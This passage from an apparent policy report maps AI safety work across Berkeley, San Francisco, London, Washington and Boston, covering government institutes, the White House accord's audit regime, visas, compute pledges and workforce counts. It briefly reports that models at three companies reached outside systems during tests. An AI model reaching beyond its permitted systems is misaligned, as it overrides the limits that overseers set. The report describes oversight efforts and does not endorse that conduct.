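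Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. The British government also moved its institute closer to the prime minister in 2026, and the institute still published findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. The end of CAISSI's public reports is therefore more worrying than its move closer to the president.

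CAISI still publishes guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the deadline for comments. Guidance like this can help other testers, but it doesn't give the public test results for particular models.

### The White House Accord

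On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and the accord includes a promise to prevent this.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

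The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described it as only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

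### Who will audit the companies?

The accord created sudden demand for AI company auditors but did not settle what an audit involves. In September's text, the auditor judges whether a company's controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes someone hired "to monitor model safety". Firms that audit companies' cybersecurity are used to checking controls, whereas testing a frontier model for dangerous behaviour requires the skills of METR, Apollo or a government institute.

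Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits of AI systems. She writes that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the greatest dangers out of the assessment. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Another auditor also calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that they would protect careful firms from careless competitors who charge less. Both auditors would benefit commercially from such rules, but they are right that the rules are missing.

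Finding enough qualified people may be harder than writing the rules. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If each of the six companies needed only 20 such experts, the total would be 120, which is more technical staff than the British institute is known to have.

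Chiodo also told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need to talk to employees, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. This would give them access to employees, but Chiodo warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended.

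METR is an obvious candidate, but it now faces the kind of suspicion that Horizon faced in 2023. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. METR examined the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

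Its competitors include Booz Allen, a defence contractor based just outside Washington, which already tests AI systems for clients. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry organisation to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

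The accord will probably create more policy work in Washington, where people will argue over standards for auditors and advise companies on meeting them. But much of the technical work may go to METR in Berkeley or to auditors inside the companies' Californian offices, so the accord could also strengthen the Bay Area.

### Influence and money

People from Washington's safety organisations have worked on some important federal policies. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of Biden's order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but PPC Land describes his June 2026 order as a revival of the review he had abolished, since both rest on the idea that officials should see powerful models before the public does.

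Safety groups deserve only part of the credit for this return. By then Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, and officials needed little help from think tanks to see why that mattered. Washington's experts did have proposals ready when officials wanted them, which may be the most that policy researchers can usually expect.

The safety groups' clearest victory over the industry came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Many technology companies and investors had wanted the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against it, but they would almost certainly have lost without the child-safety groups, state attorneys general and several Republican senators who did the same.

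The industry has far more money for politics. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than twice the average annual value of CSET's founding grant, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation.

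The safety side has wealthy supporters too. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. AI companies also don't all want the same laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation strengthens the safety side in elections but gives critics another reason to doubt its independence from AI companies.

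The industry mostly got its way in 2026 when the White House was deciding how strict to be. The consultant Craig McDonogh, quoted by PPC Land, says that Trump delayed the May order after objections from the industry, including Sacks. The review period then fell by two-thirds, much closer to what the industry wanted. Aguirre had hoped in May that the White House was giving up on self-regulation, but in September it made self-regulation official policy, and Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

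## Why people and organisations choose one city over another

AI safety work clusters in a few cities mainly because researchers benefit from being near others in the field. Family ties, immigration rules and employers that can't move keep some of the work elsewhere.

### What draws people together

Berkeley's rationalists debated where to live in late 2020, when the pandemic had scattered many of them and MIRI was considering a move to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a summary of the debate by a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, came with a spreadsheet of nearly 1,500 cells comparing possible places. The author concluded that a thriving in-person community and a sense of safety mattered more than anything else in the spreadsheet, and that MIRI should stay in the Bay Area.

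One reason was jobs. The author and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong had each worked for four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, which would have been very hard in a city with only one or two. Another reason was chance meetings. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started the new version of LessWrong if he hadn't known a particular member of the community socially. Nobody knows, however, how many useful projects never started because the people who might have begun them lived in different cities, or how many began through chance meetings in London.

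Friends probably mattered most. The author counted about 38 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and San Francisco and estimated that the community had roughly 400 people, assuming five people per house and guessing that half the community lived in one. When the author and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. Anyone who moved there and then fell out with MIRI would have had no other suitable job nearby. In the Bay Area, a programmer could leave a safety organisation for an ordinary technology company and keep the same friends.

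MIRI stayed in Berkeley. The author's second choice had been Boston, or Oxford if the community had to leave the United States. Oxford appealed partly because the Future of Humanity Institute had kept a stable community there for years. The institute closed in 2024, so Oxford would have been a risky choice.

Being near AI companies and funders also helps, though less than it might seem. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind needs close contact with the people who build Gemini, but the AI Security Institute tests American models from London. Coefficient Giving pays for offices in London, Boston, Cambridge in England and Cambridge, Massachusetts, without requiring anyone to live near its staff. People who meet grantmakers at parties may still find out earlier what those grantmakers want to fund.

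The MIRI employee suspected that the move of people to Berkeley, which some called the "Berkeley brain drain", had left groups in other cities weaker than they would otherwise have been.

### What keeps people elsewhere

Moving to California for a trial year is easier for a recent graduate than for someone with a working partner and children at school, who often can't go, however worried they are about AI. Governments usually want their AI testers near ministers and classified systems, and a professor with a permanent post at MIT has little reason to give it up. According to *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025), an article from the London think tank Chatham House, AI researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree, which favours places with strong universities. The article also warns that British start-ups have trouble raising money, which matters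 to a safety company that hopes to rely on investment instead of grants.

Higher pay draws people to California, though current advertisements don't allow a clean comparison between cities. The AI Security Institute pays technical staff below its most senior posts at most about $195,000, which is 23% less than the top of the range Google DeepMind advertises for a safety engineer in its American offices. Some of that gap reflects the difference between government and company pay. San Francisco's high rents probably also absorb part of the extra money.

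Trainees don't face the same pay gap. In summer 2026, LASR Labs in London and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative each paid between $1,100 and $1,250 a week. A move to California therefore becomes more tempting later in a career, when people are also more likely to have families.

### Visas

The main American visa for skilled foreign workers is the H-1B, which an employer has to apply for. Companies compete for 85,000 new ones a year, mostly through a lottery, while universities are exempt from the limit. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B application for a worker outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it, so it may no longer apply.

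A frontier company can afford $100,000 for a researcher it really wants. For a nonprofit like the Boston initiative, that is close to a year's salary for the person it wanted to hire to run its new biology fellowship. The alternative is usually the O-1 visa, which has no annual limit but requires evidence of "extraordinary ability", such as prizes or influential publications. Someone who has just finished a first fellowship is unlikely to have enough of either.

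*The UK's Global Talent route for researchers and academics* (2026), by the British law firm Irwin Mitchell, presents Britain as an alternative for people put off by the American fees, though the firm sells immigration advice.

Most foreign researchers who come to Britain for a job need either a Skilled Worker visa, which an employer sponsors, or a Global Talent visa, which is for recognised or potential leaders in a field. These were the costs of a three-year stay for one person applying from abroad, under the fees that took effect on 8 April 2026:

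| Cost | Skilled Worker | Global Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Application, including any endorsement | £819 | £766 |
| Health surcharge | £3,105 | £3,105 |
| Employer's certificate of sponsorship | £525 | None |
| Employer's skills charge (medium or large employer) | £3,960 | None |
| Total | £8,409 | £3,871 |

The Skilled Worker figures come from Irwin Mitchell and the Global Talent application fees from the Home Office (2026). Skilled Worker applicants inside Britain pay £943 instead of £819, according to NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026). UK Visas and Immigration's *UK visa fees* lists a newer fee table from 8 October, so some of these amounts may have changed. Even so, the more expensive British visa cost about $11,300, roughly a ninth of the American payment alone.

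The Global Talent visa also lets its holder change jobs freely, which matters in a field of short contracts and small organisations. The difficulty is getting an endorsement from a recognised body. Most researchers need one, though prizewinners do not, according to Capital Law's *Global Talent Visa Update*. Since August 2026 more than 100 companies have been able to support researchers' applications.

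Someone on a UK Skilled Worker visa who loses their job has to find another sponsor or leave the country. In the October Budget the government said it would work towards giving the most highly skilled up to six months to do so. Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’* also reports that from spring 2027 the minimum salary for each occupation will fall from the median wage to the 25th percentile. This should help small nonprofits hire junior foreign staff, whereas AI companies already pay far more than either minimum.

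Ministers have also promised refunds, but these are less generous than they sound. In January they announced a plan to refund visa fees for academics in AI and some other subjects, according to Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026). A separate scheme for growing businesses pays up to £5,000 for each foreign recruit and their family, and up to £25,000 a year for each business. It runs until 1 March 2027 unless ministers extend it. Vialto Partners, an immigration advisory firm, says this scheme covers only visa application fees. For a single Skilled Worker, those fees are £819 of the £8,409.

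In November 2025 the government proposed making most visa holders wait ten years, and some of them 15, before they could settle permanently in Britain. It also proposed assessing a researcher's spouse separately, so one partner might qualify years before the other. *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (Salmon, 2026) reports that ministers softened parts of the plan this November but left some points unclear. The application to settle costs £3,226, up from £155 in 2003, according to the Migration Observatory, a research group at Oxford.

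Foreigners who want to start an organisation in Britain may soon lose one visa route. Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance* reports that the government's migration advisers want to end the visa because the businesses it brought in did poorly. Ministers don't have to accept the advice.

For now, Britain looks like the easier country for a foreign researcher to enter for a few years, but it is much less clear that it is the better one to settle in long term.

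### Compute and Nvidia's pledge

AI safety experiments need compute, the computing power from large numbers of specialised chips. Researchers can use these chips over the internet, so they don't need to live near a data centre. Location still affects access, because governments and donors often reserve compute for researchers in one country. For example, the AI Security Institute provided Geodesic with $500,000 of computing time.

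In mid-October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of compute over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, it could in principle support 100 projects a year on the scale of Geodesic's. Researchers will get access to machines in Britain run by Nvidia's cloud partners, not cash (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). When Nvidia announced the pledge, no one had signed a contract, and Nvidia still had to choose the providers, settle the technical design and agree commercial terms.

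Most of the compute is meant for the wider British safety community. A smaller part will go to BOLD at Oxford; SOFAIR, a lab for fundamental AI research at University College London; and Imperial College London, for work on safety engineering and robotics. A week after the announcement, Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026).

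Nvidia itself valued the chip access it pledged at $250 million, so the pledge may cost the company much less. Researchers will also use Nvidia's software for running and securing agents. In *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026), the analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay says that people who work mainly with one company's tools may produce safety tests that reflect those tools. He wants the government to insist on open publication and to connect the work to its own testing programme. That seems sensible, and it would be easier to arrange before anyone signs a contract.

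The pledge is unlikely to bring many people to Britain by itself. Five days earlier, Nvidia had promised American science four times as much, though not specifically for safety, and the frontier companies give their own researchers far more compute than most universities can. The pledge could do more for people already in Britain who would otherwise join a company for access to chips.

### Should there be more hubs?

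The main argument for spreading out is that some people can't move. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* makes this argument about both founders and people changing careers, and names Seattle, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal among the North American cities with many technology workers and no safety hub. It also argues that a field whose members mostly live in one place may slip into groupthink, and that disagreement between Britain and the Bay Area already improves the work of both.

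Some effective altruists have made a narrower proposal, to leave existing organisations where they are but stop treating the Bay Area as the default for new ones. A group working on biological threats might do better in Boston, and one trying to influence Congress belongs in Washington. The usual reply is that a new organisation gives up a lot by starting far from funders and similar groups. The American East Coast is also less of a single hub than it looks on a map. A researcher in London can meet someone in Oxford or Cambridge every week, but few people would travel between Boston and Washington that often.

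The evidence for the argument about people who can't or won't move is fairly good, but it supports new employers more than new offices. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic have together hired well over 100 technical and safety staff in London, at least some of whom would not have gone to California. Office space alone has been less of a draw, as MATS found with its Berkeley office in 2024. A shared office in Denver also wouldn't fix the slow hiring described in *New talent is coming to AI safety*.

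The groupthink argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it beyond researchers telling Habryka that they think better away from Berkeley. A new office would probably depend on Coefficient Giving and recruit its first staff from existing hubs, so it could easily end up with the same opinions it was meant to counter. Finding out whether London's research differs from Berkeley's requires comparing the research itself.

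Cost is a weaker objection than it seems. Good managers are scarcer than money, and *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* notes that funding isn't generally what holds the field back. The known grants to London's main shared office total less than some AI companies would offer a single star researcher.

The most serious objection to spreading safety work across more cities is the loss of concentration, but it applies mainly to small centres. People can find a second safety job in London, but mostly can't in Prague, Montreal or Boston. A dozen more cities like those three might bring new people into the field without keeping many of them. Two or three more cities with several employers each would be worth much more.

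One reader thought a Boston hub was overdue but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum. A funder could judge a city's momentum the way a MIRI employee assessed New Hampshire, by listing real people and asking how many would move there or stay.

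## Measuring whether Berkeley's share has fallen

London, Washington and several other centres have clearly grown since 2022, but Berkeley's share of the work could have stayed the same if Berkeley grew just as fast. Suppose, though, that a region has 200 of a field's 400 workers, and three years later it has 450 of 1,100. Its workforce has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 50% to 41% because the number of workers elsewhere has more than tripled, from 200 to 650.

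A local count is enough to measure growth in one city, but measuring Berkeley's share requires a count of the whole field, by city, at two dates. Nobody seems to have published one.

### Counting the whole field

The totals in the example come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that the field has grown from about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 to about 1,100. One FTE is one person working full-time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. Technical research doubled from about 300 FTEs to 600. Non-technical work, such as policy research and campaigning, rose from about 100 to 500, accounting for about 400 of the 700 added FTEs.

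The author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. For organisations that also did other work, the author guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. The search produced 70 technical entries and 45 non-technical ones.

The starting figure, from the same author's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), is uncertain. Two other estimates at the time put the field at about 300 people, but a commenter pointed out that both drew on the same database, AI Watch, so their agreement is weak evidence. The 2025 search found organisations that the earlier one had missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching.

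A researcher at CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, made the main objection to the 2025 count, which is that it covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It therefore misses many academics who work on AI safety, some of them full-time, without using the label or belonging to such a group. The researcher added that the lists omit many Chinese groups, and that CHAI had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 in the table. The author agreed that the post used safety organisations as a stand-in for the field.

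There are also overcounts. The non-technical list counts 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them study the risks of very advanced AI.

Academics are spread over many universities, so including them would probably lower Berkeley's share in both years. It might also make the fall steeper, because most of the growth in safety papers at the main machine learning conferences since 2019 has come from researchers with no visible tie to a safety organisation.

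### A rough tally by city

The lists in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* don't include locations, but most of the larger technical organisations have a known main base. The table below counts all of an organisation's technical FTEs at its main base. It leaves out a duplicate entry for Apart Research, a largely remote organisation. The 2022 column covers organisations founded by then, including three that have since closed or stopped technical work.

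| Main base | 2022 | 2025 | Entries counted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 101 (26%) | 122 (20%) | METR 31, MATS 20, Constellation 18, FAR AI 15, CHAI 10, Redwood 10, Jacob Steinhardt's university group 9, Dawn Song's university group 5, Alignment Research Center 4 |
| San Francisco and Stanford | 80 (20%) | 109 (18%) | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, OpenAI 15, Center for AI Safety 5 |
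| London | 40 (10%) | 119 (19%) | AI Security Institute 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo 19, Conjecture 10, LISA and related programmes 10 |
| Boston area | 32 (8%) | 32 (5%) | David Bau's group 12, MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group 10, Max Tegmark's group 5, Harvard student team 5 |
| Elsewhere, remote or unclear | 143 (36%) | 232 (38%) | All other entries, including small groups in the cities above |
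| Total | 396 | 614 | |

On these figures, Berkeley's staff grew by about a fifth, but its share fell from 26% to 20%. London's staff tripled and its share nearly doubled. The Bay Area's share fell from 46% to 38%, still twice London's.

The 2022 column uses each organisation's 2025 size, because the lists contain no earlier figures, so the comparison shows only the effect of organisations opening and closing. MATS, FAR AI and Constellation were young in 2022 and presumably smaller, which would make Berkeley's 26% too high. But the list gives METR's start date as 2023, although it already existed before then as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Counting METR in both years would raise Berkeley's 2022 share to 31%.

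Anthropic's entry is the most doubtful. The table lists 40 technical safety staff for the whole company, but by April 2026 it had about 60 safety researchers in London alone. For the Bay Area to have kept its 46% share, Anthropic would have needed about 130 safety researchers in California in 2025. Adding Anthropic's London team and raising the AI Security Institute's entry to 100, to match its current technical staff, increases the number needed to about 225.

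Anthropic had about 1,300 employees in the Bay Area in January 2026, so a team of 225 safety researchers there would have been 17% of them. Safety researchers made up almost a third of its London office. The proportion in the Bay Area should be lower, because most of the company's engineering, sales and administration is probably in California, but 17% is plausible. The Bay Area's share of technical safety work may therefore not have fallen.

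Every researcher Anthropic adds in San Francisco lowers Berkeley's share of the total. With the larger London figures and 225 Anthropic researchers in California, Berkeley's share in 2025 would be 13% instead of 20%.

The count also leaves out most trainees, and so understates Berkeley's share. MATS appears with 20 FTEs, but its summer 2026 programme had 120 fellows, most of them in Berkeley. Fellows do research during the programme, even if they leave after a few months.

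### The largest employers

Combining the technical and non-technical lists gives 11 organisations with at least 25 FTEs, the last three of them tied for ninth place:

- The AI Security Institute has 75, and the EU's AI Office has 50.
- Anthropic, Google DeepMind, GovAI and Apart Research have 40 each.
- METR has 31 and Goodfire 29.
- OpenAI, CFI and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have 25 each.

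Together they have 420. London's three (the institute, DeepMind and GovAI) have 37% of these, and San Francisco's three have 22%. METR, the only one based in Berkeley, has 7%.

London does better on the non-technical list than on the technical one because many of the biggest policy employers are in Europe. The four largest entries on the non-technical list are the EU's AI Office, GovAI, the AI Security Institute's policy staff and CFI, none of which is in California. Because non-technical work grew much faster than technical work, Berkeley would probably have lost some of its share even if its research groups had grown as fast as everyone else's.

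The ranking depends on the same poor company figures. It also puts all of DeepMind's safety staff in London, although some work in California.

Counting offices instead of people would be worse. An older study of general AI research, CSET's *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity*, found that 68% of the 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were outside the United States, but 68% of the AI staff at the companies it studied were inside the country. Similarly, many new safety offices could open in London, Zurich or Singapore while most of the workforce remained in California.

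### What the publication data can show

ETO, the Georgetown observatory, has the most systematic data on academic articles. These are ETO's figures for four of the leading countries from 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |

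Britain's output rose by about a third relative to America's. The United States still had almost five times as many articles over the whole period, and its lead was slightly larger in the most cited tenth of articles, at 1,643 to 313.

These shares aren't comparable with ETO's earlier figures. For 2017 to 2022, ETO found American authors on 40% of articles, or 36% in another version of its data. Missing information probably explains part of the drop to 21%, since some articles don't record where their authors work and the ten leading countries now account for less than 60% of the total. Rapid growth in China and India, including a 1,481% rise in India's output, explains some of the rest.

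The data are even less useful for measuring Berkeley's share. ETO trained a machine learning model to pick out the articles, using what its *Still a drop in the bucket* calls a "very broad definition" of AI safety, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles it shouldn't. An article on gender bias from Pittsburgh counts as much towards the American total as one on deceptive models from Berkeley. The total also covers the whole country, so it wouldn't change if every alignment researcher in Berkeley moved to Boston.

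ETO lists some universities separately. The University of California, Berkeley, produced 412 articles between 2019 and 2024, fewer than Carnegie Mellon (646), MIT (452) or Stanford (445). That is about 3.5% of the American total and less than 1% of the world total. Berkeley's share of the world's most cited articles was higher, at about 1.6% (87 articles).

Those figures give the relative size of Berkeley's academic contribution, but they cover a single period, so they can't show whether its share rose or fell. They also omit most of the work done by the city's nonprofits.

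### Job advertisements by place

Job advertisements are a closer measure of where people can build a career. In an undated reply to *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a LessWrong user counted the AI safety and policy jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 112 jobs, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) were in London and 35 were elsewhere or remote.

This count is a snapshot and probably several years old. It would be a useful baseline if someone repeated it today with the same categories. The board's San Francisco filter may also include Berkeley, in which case the reply's figures combine the two cities.

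Zurek's much larger study, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), covers advertisements on the same board between March 2023 and March 2026. It sorts them by employer and skill but not by city. Anthropic placed 253 and the AI Security Institute 215, or 85% as many, which fits the picture of London as the main centre outside California. Six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, together placed 645, or 18% of the total.

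But almost half of the companies' advertisements asked for skills in information security, such as protecting networks from intruders. This work can help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but many people who do it wouldn't call themselves AI safety researchers. Leaving them out would greatly reduce the companies' total.

Zurek also notes that many organisations fill posts, especially senior ones, without advertising, that one advertisement may lead to several hires, and that an employer may advertise the same post twice. The job board lets users filter by city, so someone with the underlying data could probably sort all three years of advertisements by place. Even with these faults, that would test the trend better than anything now available.

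### Surveys of where people live

Surveys can measure residence directly, but no available survey covers AI safety staff specifically. The best series is the survey of effective altruists run by the research group Rethink Priorities. For 2020, the group found slightly more respondents in the Bay Area than in London. London was ahead by 2022 and still ahead in 2024.

| Survey year | Bay Area | London |
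|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| 2022 | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 5.7% | 6.7% |

Washington's share was 3.8% in 2024. Apart from a spike in 2015, it has risen since the survey's early years, and *EA Survey 2024* suggests that a turn towards policy work may be the reason. Elsey and Moss warn against treating changes in a city's share as real growth or decline, because an energetic local organiser can persuade many more people to answer. London's share also fell between 2022 and 2024, so the series doesn't show people steadily moving from California to Britain.

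Most respondents live outside the major hubs, and many work on global poverty or animal welfare, or have ordinary jobs. British respondents gave AI risk a somewhat higher priority than American respondents. This makes it slightly more likely that London's lead extends to people interested in AI safety, but it doesn't show how many of them work in the field.

LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, which covers the rationalist community, includes 95 respondents living in the United States and 20 in Britain. The sample is small, and the results by country don't show how many of the US respondents lived in Berkeley.

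### Berkeley or San Francisco?

Much of the growth near Berkeley has been across the bay in San Francisco. In January 2026 Anthropic had 2,500 employees worldwide, including 1,300 in the Bay Area, according to SFist's *Anthropic signs lease for entire 27-story downtown tower* (2026). It had just leased an entire 420,000-square-foot building in central San Francisco, more than two and a half times the size of its new London office. Within months it leased more space a block away, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic leases more office space in San Francisco* (2026), and it planned to move its headquarters into the first building during 2027.

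OpenAI is larger still. The Real Deal's *AI giant Anthropic expands San Francisco headquarters* (2025) reports that OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters covers nearly a million square feet, about 11 times the space the company has taken in London. Most of the people in these buildings don't work on safety, but if safety staff were even a small, steady fraction of each company, San Francisco would be adding them faster than Berkeley's nonprofits could.

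Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed jobs in several American and European cities. The company's alignment science team was recruiting in San Francisco and London, while several safeguards jobs were only in San Francisco.

Working in Berkeley rather than San Francisco makes little difference to a researcher's daily life but more to the work. METR and Redwood have no product to sell and can publish a finding that embarrasses a company without asking its permission. Anthropic's researchers can use its newest models, but they work for a business with customers and, since November 2026, public shareholders. If safety staff moved from Berkeley's nonprofits to San Francisco's companies, the Bay Area would keep its share of them but would still be a different place from what it was in 2022.

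### People, money and power

Berkeley's share of the people paid to work on AI safety has probably fallen since 2022. The evidence is fairly good because the biggest new employers are elsewhere and because better figures for the companies would lower the estimate of Berkeley's share further. The size of the fall is much less certain. A drop from about a quarter of technical staff to between an eighth and a fifth fits the tally, but the estimate of a quarter depends on guesses about how large each organisation was in 2022.

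It is mostly unclear whether the Bay Area as a whole has lost share, though it still appears to have more technical safety staff than any other region. Anthropic and OpenAI could easily provide headcounts by city, which would probably settle the question.

The Bay Area's share of money can differ widely from its share of people. Another older CSET study of the wider AI industry, *AI Hubs in the United States*, found that the Bay Area had half of American AI investment but only about a quarter of the talent. In AI safety, the largest philanthropic funder was in San Francisco from 2017 to 2022, and it now pays for many of the offices and fellowships in other cities. Growth in London, Boston and Cambridge has therefore done little to move control of philanthropic money out of California.

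Government funding has changed more. Britain has committed £480 million to the AI Security Institute since 2023, and officials and ministers in London decide how to spend it. Excluding companies' internal budgets, California therefore probably controls a smaller share of safety funding than it did. The leading companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders can't calculate California's share of all safety funding or tell whether it has fallen.

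Decisions about frontier models are the most concentrated of all, and Berkeley never had much formal control over them. They depend little on where employees live. Anthropic, whose executive offices are in San Francisco, could base half its safety researchers in London without giving anyone there a vote. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to its seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though Anthropic's independent trust would still generally choose most of the board.

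At Google, decisions about AI have moved from London towards Mountain View. Governments have gained some influence. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, and the White House persuaded two companies to delay the British institute's access to new models. But a few companies in the Bay Area still hold most of the West's power to train, release or withhold a frontier model. This is the firmest of these conclusions because it rests on public information about company headquarters and legal powers rather than on estimates of staff.

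## Who does safety work outside the Bay Area

The growth of AI safety work in London, Washington and Boston has so far brought some new kinds of people into the field, but it has also given the kinds of people already there more places to work. Governments have hired intelligence officials and security specialists, many of whom probably had little contact with effective altruism or LessWrong. But employers still rely on recommendations from people they know, and the same few funders and fellowships are active in every city.

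### Ways in

The AI Security Institute in London probably has the most varied staff. According to UK AISI's *About*, its interim director in mid-2026 was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Policy and operations staff came from Downing Street, national security bodies, start-ups and large companies. Christopher Summerfield, a research director, is a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford.

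UK AISI's requirements depend on the job. In an advertisement for its *Misuse Red Team*, it asks for papers in leading machine learning journals or conferences and experience with language models. Pay starts at £65,000 for junior staff. In another advertisement, it accepts people who have written risk analyses in cybersecurity, national security or some other field, so a counter-terrorism analyst could meet that requirement without having worked on AI.

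Academics can sometimes do safety work without leaving their universities. The institute's Alignment Project funds the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI systems under control.

Engineers and other professionals more often retrain. MATS employs a research manager who spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and changed careers in 2025 after a BlueDot course. Another MATS manager previously spent 12 years at Google studying how people use its products. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience.

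Full-time fellowships exclude many mid-career people. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for those who can't leave a job or family for months to train abroad.

Students often start in university groups like those at Harvard and MIT. Rationalists and effective altruists use the same routes but tend to hear about openings first. ARENA advertises on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and on its own mailing list, because it wants applicants who already know something about the subject.

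### Gender, age and education

ARENA has published some of the most detailed figures for London. Its two courses in 2026 attracted rather different people:

| | January–February | May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Women | 10 (34%) | 7 (27%) |
| Held or were studying for a doctorate | 7 (24%) | 12 (46%) |
| Software engineers | 7 | 1 |
| Already in AI safety work or a fellowship | 3 | 8 |
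| Cybersecurity specialists | 1 | 1 |

The winter participants were mostly in their mid-twenties to early thirties, according to ARENA, and many were engineers hoping to change career. The summer group included people trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Participants came from Britain and elsewhere in Europe, North America, India, Turkey and Argentina, among other places. Each course had fewer than 30 people, so admitting a few different applicants could have changed these percentages a lot.

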